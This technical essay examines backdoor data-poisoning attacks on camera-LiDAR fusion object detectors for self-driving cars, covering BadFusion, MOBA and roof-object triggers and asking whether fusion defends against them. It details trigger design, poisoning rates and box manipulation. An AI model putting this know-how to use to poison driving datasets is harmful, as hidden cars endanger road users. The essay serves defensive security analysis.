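The defences so far look for the trigger in the LiDAR data or in a model that reads it. A camera adds a second view of the same car, in which a trigger such as a ball on the roof may have no effect. Whether that helps depends mostly on where the system combines the two sensors' data. In published tests, when one network reads both sensors and trains on poisoned bounding boxes, a trigger planted in either sensor's training data can control the result. If the system instead merges the outputs of two separately trained detectors, the camera detector should still find the car, but nobody seems to have tested this against a backdoor.

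### Where the sensors meet

To combine the sensors inside one network, a designer has to match points in space with pixels. A point at sideways position $x$, vertical position $y$ and forward distance $z$ from the camera appears in the image at

$$u=f\,\frac{x}{z}+u_0,\qquad v=f\,\frac{y}{z}+v_0,$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $(u_0,v_0)$ is the centre of the image. MVX-Net, a camera-LiDAR version of VoxelNet, uses this projection to find the pixel for each LiDAR point. It then appends the image features at that pixel to the point's own values, and the later layers process the enriched points. The lookup can also happen once per voxel instead of once per point.

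*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacked MVX-Net, Focals Conv-F and EPNet, three networks in which the LiDAR points determine which parts of the image reach the detector. Focals Conv-F adds image features only to the LiDAR features that it predicts to be important. EPNet interpolates between neighbouring pixels and estimates at each point how much weight to give the image.

Newer designs such as BEVFusion combine camera and LiDAR data in a bird's-eye view. The network estimates a depth for each image region, spreads the image features over an overhead map, and merges that map with one built from the point cloud. The camera can then contribute even where no laser pulse came back.

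The remaining option, often called late fusion, runs one complete detector on the images and another on the point cloud, then uses a rule to merge their lists of boxes.

### The arguments on each side

Zhang and colleagues name sensor fusion as one straightforward defence against their roof-object attack. A system that combines LiDAR results with those from a camera or radar may still detect the car. They add that researchers have also attacked cameras and radar, so an attacker could try to attack every sensor. For future work, they propose a "combined" trigger, in which an object on the roof changes the point cloud and a sticker in specific colours changes the image.

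Research on evasion attacks gives some support to adding a camera as a defence. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* reports that LiDAR spoofing attacks that had worked on LiDAR-only perception could not disrupt camera-LiDAR fusion. It also presents a new spoofing attack that uses the context of the scene. *Fusion Is Not Enough*, by Cheng, Choi and colleagues, describes fusion as a recognised general defence, then attacks fusion networks through the camera alone, which is usually considered the less important sensor.

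Those attackers had to work with whatever balance between the sensors the network had already learned. A backdoor attacker can change that balance, because the network learns from the poisoned boxes how much each sensor should count. Suppose a network adds up evidence for a car and converts the total into a confidence $s=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The numbers are invented:

- The car's appearance in the image contributes 3, its shape in the point cloud contributes 3, and a constant subtracts 2. The total is $a=4$ and the confidence is 0.98.
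- To hide the car with a confidence of 0.02, the trigger has to bring the total down to −4, so it must contribute −8.
- Without the camera, the total would start at 1 and the trigger would need only −5.

Adding a camera makes the backdoor harder to learn, but training can compensate by enlarging one weight. As with any backdoor, clean frames don't prevent this. The car's image looks the same in the poisoned frames as in thousands of clean frames where the car has a correct box, so training can't attribute the false label to the image and attributes it to the trigger instead.

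### A trigger in the image only

Chaturvedi and colleagues placed their trigger in the camera image and left the point cloud unchanged. They chose the camera because it can record a small sticker, while a LiDAR needs a large object such as a cargo bag to record a clear trigger.

The projection step interferes with an image trigger. The patch was 15 by 15 pixels, but typically only 25 to 35 of those 225 pixels coincide with a LiDAR point, and the network ignores the rest. The pixels used also differ from frame to frame. A detailed pattern that works on an ordinary image detector would therefore reach the fusion network as a few scattered pixels.

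The attack, BadFusion, solves this by giving the patch a single solid colour, so it doesn't matter which of its pixels the network samples, and by putting it where the car's LiDAR points are densest. For the training frames, the attacker finds that place by projecting the car's points from the matching point cloud onto the image and sliding a window over them. When the model is in use, the attacker can't access the victim's LiDAR data, so Chaturvedi and colleagues trained an image detector, Faster R-CNN, to predict the densest region from the picture alone. Using these predictions instead of the true LiDAR data lowered the attack's success by only 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

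They poisoned 15% of KITTI's 3,712 training frames and changed the boxes in them. For the resizing attack, they made the boxes 75% smaller. For the disappearance attack, they kept each box but halved or doubled its $x$ and $z$ coordinates, which moves it along the line of sight. A car 20 metres ahead is then labelled as 10 or 40 metres away.

The stated reason for moving the boxes instead of deleting them is that a deleted box drops out of the training objective, so the network learns nothing from it. This conflicts with the roof-object attack, where deletion worked because the loss also penalises detections at places without a box. Moving a box has the same effect at the car's true position, and it also trains the network to detect a car at the new position, which is usually empty road.

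The test used validation cars that KITTI rates as easy and that a clean network detects. The table shows the results for resizing. The last column gives the success rates of three earlier image triggers, OptimizedTrigger, BadDet and UntarOD, on the same networks.

| Network | Clean mAP, unpoisoned | Clean mAP, poisoned | mAP with the patch | Success of BadFusion | Success of earlier image triggers |
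|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 93.8% | 88.7% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 49.5%, 39.3%, 46.7% |
| Focals Conv-F | 94.8% | 95.1% | 28.0% | 90.5% | 5.5%, 6.9%, 7.9% |
| EPNet | 94.4% | 95.7% | 8.3% | 92.4% | 95.5%, 5.9%, 92.0% |

The text of the paper gives 94.3% for EPNet, but that is the result with access to the LiDAR data.

Chaturvedi and colleagues define resizing success as the ratio by which the boxes shrink. If the 75% reduction refers to volume, the average shrinkage could hardly exceed 75%, so success rates above 90% would have to be percentages of cars resized. If it refers to each dimension, the volume falls by 98%, and the rates could be average reductions in volume. Either way, the shrunken boxes fail KITTI's overlap rule, which explains the low mAP with the patch.

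The results for the earlier triggers come closest to showing that fusion can block an attack. On Focals Conv-F, these triggers had almost no effect. On MVX-Net, their success rates look moderate, but clean mAP fell to between 19% and 65% because the network shrank boxes whether or not the patch was there. Such a model would fail even a basic check on clean data.

Two of the three earlier triggers worked against EPNet. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this to its interpolation, which lets pixels between the LiDAR points influence the result. The protection on the other two networks therefore came from discarding most of the image, which also removes information useful for ordinary detection.

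BadFusion does not report testing its patch on a clean network, but the low rates on Focals Conv-F partly make up for the missing test. Image patches of the same size did little harm to that network even after poisoning, so BadFusion's 90.5% rate probably comes from the backdoor.

The disappearance attack on MVX-Net succeeded 94.7% of the time with the boxes moved closer and 89.9% with them moved farther away. The first figure is doubtful. A detector that misses 95% of cars should have an mAP below 10%, but the paper reports 19.0%. The success rate and the mAP may cover different sets of cars.

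The attack's success also depends on the patch and on which cars are poisoned. Enlarging the patch to 20 by 20 pixels at the same poisoning rate lowered success on MVX-Net from 95.3% to 62.4%. Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute this drop to wider variation in how many pixels coincide with LiDAR points. Choosing poisoned cars with a lopsided distribution of that number reduced success to 60.6% in one case and cut clean mAP to 40.2%. A patch with a few pixels of another colour, closer to a real decal, succeeded 79.5% of the time.

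Image noise, JPEG compression and stronger regularisation left the success rate at 93% or higher. These are mild tests for a solid-coloured patch, since noise of at most 10 brightness levels out of 255 hardly changes its colour.

Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest using a sticker on a car as the real-world trigger, but they ran every test digitally. A sticker of width $w$ at distance $z$ appears about $fw/z$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 720 pixels, roughly that of KITTI's camera, a 30-centimetre sticker is 30 pixels wide at 7 metres, 15 at 14 metres and 10 at 22 metres. Digital patches between 10 and 30 pixels wide succeeded 90% to 97% of the time, so the change in size with distance is probably not the main difficulty.

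Changes in light and viewing angle could matter more. *Detector Collapse* (2024), a study of backdoors in image detectors, tested physical triggers photographed from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Fixed-pattern triggers became much less effective as distance and angle changed. The attack worked physically with a real basketball as the trigger, after the backdoor was trained on the general appearance of a basketball.

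### A trigger in the point cloud only

*MOBA* describes the opposite arrangement, in which the researchers poisoned the point clouds in MVX-Net's training data but left the camera images unaltered. They used the same digital version of their painted sign as for the LiDAR-only detectors, and tested the network on the same outdoor recordings.

Against MVX-Net, the attack resized boxes with a success rate of 95.91%, slightly higher than against the LiDAR-only detectors, and mAP on cars with the sign was 4.8%. The camera recorded the real sign, which looks like a "Baby on Board" decal. The attack worked even though MVX-Net's training images had shown no such decal on the poisoned cars.

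*MOBA* reports a 63.26% success rate for a version of BadFusion adapted to use MOBA's rectangular sign, with the LiDAR trigger added to its point clouds. The comparison therefore doesn't test an image-only trigger or show that LiDAR is the better sensor to attack. A MOBA version without distance scaling had a higher success rate, 79.6%, but the adapted BadFusion reduced mAP further, to 12.2% compared with 26.4%, so the ranking of the attacks depends on the measure.

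The closest thing to a test of the camera's effect is a comparison between MVX-Net and VoxelNet, the LiDAR network it builds on. With 5% of frames poisoned, the sign succeeded 65% of the time on MVX-Net and 70% on VoxelNet. With 10%, the rates were 69% and 90%, and with 15% the difference disappeared. This fits the invented example above, in which the backdoor needs more training to overcome the camera's evidence but still works. The evidence is thin because the test set was small and the paper gives only one result for each setting.

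The disappearance rate on MVX-Net was only 58.3%, but mAP fell by 99.8%, so nearly all the remaining boxes must have been too far from the true size or position to count as detections. A badly placed box may still be much better than none for a driving system, and the paper doesn't show how wrong these boxes were. The 58.3% may also rest on very few cars, since it equals 7 out of 12 or 28 out of 48.

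As of October 2026, nobody seems to have tested a backdoor on a bird's-eye-view fusion network. Parsons and Li's June 2026 overview of known backdoors in LiDAR detection lists only BadFusion and *MOBA* as attacks that involve a camera, and their own experiments use LiDAR alone. The overview also credits *MOBA* with results on the detector CenterPoint, which does not appear in *MOBA*'s tables. The EPNet result suggests that a bird's-eye-view network would be more vulnerable to image triggers, because it doesn't discard the pixels between LiDAR points. The argument about joint training applies unchanged to LiDAR triggers in such a network.

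### Merging two detectors

Zhang and colleagues' defence applies better to late fusion. If the camera detector trains separately and on clean data, the roof object cannot have affected its training. No published study seems to have tested a fused system against a backdoor either, so the case that fusion protects against the attack rests on calculation.

Suppose the backdoored LiDAR detector misses 95% of cars with the trigger, the camera detector misses 5% of all cars, and the misses are independent. These rates are invented. If the system accepts a car that either detector reports, it misses one only when both fail:

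$$0.95\times0.05=4.75\%.$$

If it requires both detectors to report the car, it keeps the car only when both succeed, and so misses

$$1-0.05\times0.95=95.25\%.$$

To compare these with normal driving, we assume that the LiDAR detector misses 5% of cars without the trigger. We also assume that the LiDAR detector reports a non-existent object in 2% of frames and the camera detector does so in 4%.

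| Rule | Cars missed, no trigger | Cars missed, trigger present | Frames with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| Either detector is enough | 0.25% | 4.75% | 5.9% |
| Both must agree | 9.75% | 95.25% | below 0.1% |

Accepting an object that either detector reports limits the attack, but it leaves the system with little more than its camera. The attack still raises the miss rate nineteenfold, from 0.25% to 4.75%. This rule also accepts the false alarms of both detectors. At ten frames a second, a 5.9% false-alarm rate produces a false object about every 1.7 seconds, and a car that brakes for each one is also dangerous. Tracking objects over several frames removes many of these false alarms, but a developer under pressure to reduce needless braking has a reason to require both detectors to agree. Under that rule, the attack is almost exactly as effective as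 it would be against LiDAR alone.

Intermediate rules can behave much like the agreement rule. If the system averages the two confidences and keeps boxes above 0.5, a car that gets 0.8 from the camera and nothing from the LiDAR scores 0.4 and is dropped. Keeping any box that either detector is very confident about would avoid this, but would also let through some extra false objects.

Late fusion helps less against the other two goals. A camera measures distance and length poorly compared with a LiDAR, so a merging rule would normally use the LiDAR detector's box, even if an attack has shrunk it. When the LiDAR detector reports a pedestrian as a car, as in the attack by Parsons and Li, the two detectors disagree about the class. Requiring the same class from both would discard the pedestrian, while accepting either report would leave a pedestrian and a car in the same place, which should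 at least make the vehicle stop.

### When both detectors miss the same car

The 4.75% depends on independence. In general, the share of cars that both detectors miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{LiDAR misses})\times P(\text{camera misses}\mid\text{LiDAR misses}).$$

An attacker can raise the camera's miss rate without tampering with the camera detector, by choosing when and where to park. If the camera misses 40% of unlit cars at night, a system that accepts a detection from either the camera or the LiDAR misses 38% of the cars with the trigger.

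Shared training data is the greater worry, because the developer may use the same frames and boxes for both detectors. The harm depends on whether the trigger is visible in the images. The roof-object study altered 14% of the frames and deleted the boxes of two-thirds of the vehicles in each, so about 9% of all vehicles lacked a box. If the attacker inserted the trigger only in the point cloud, those vehicles look like any others in the images, and the camera detector's loss is smallest when it gives every vehicle a confidence of about 0.91. The detector then has slightly lower confidence for all vehicles but learns no backdoor.

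If the trigger object also appears in the camera images, the camera detector can learn the same rule as the LiDAR detector. An attacker could paint the object into the images, or add a coloured sticker to them, as in the combined trigger that Zhang and colleagues propose. An attacker who contributes recordings of real cars carrying the object, with the boxes deleted, doesn't need to edit the images, because both sensors record the trigger. *Detector Collapse* shows that an image detector can learn a basketball as a trigger, and an exercise ball has already worked as a LiDAR trigger. If each detector missed 95% of the cars with the ball, a system that accepts a detection from either one would still miss about 90% of them, even if the misses were independent.

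A developer who relies on the camera as a safeguard therefore needs to train the camera detector on frames and annotations from other contributors. Disagreements between the two detectors can then also help reveal an attack. If the camera detector repeatedly finds a nearby car that the LiDAR detector misses despite hundreds of points on it, someone should check the car's roof for a trigger.
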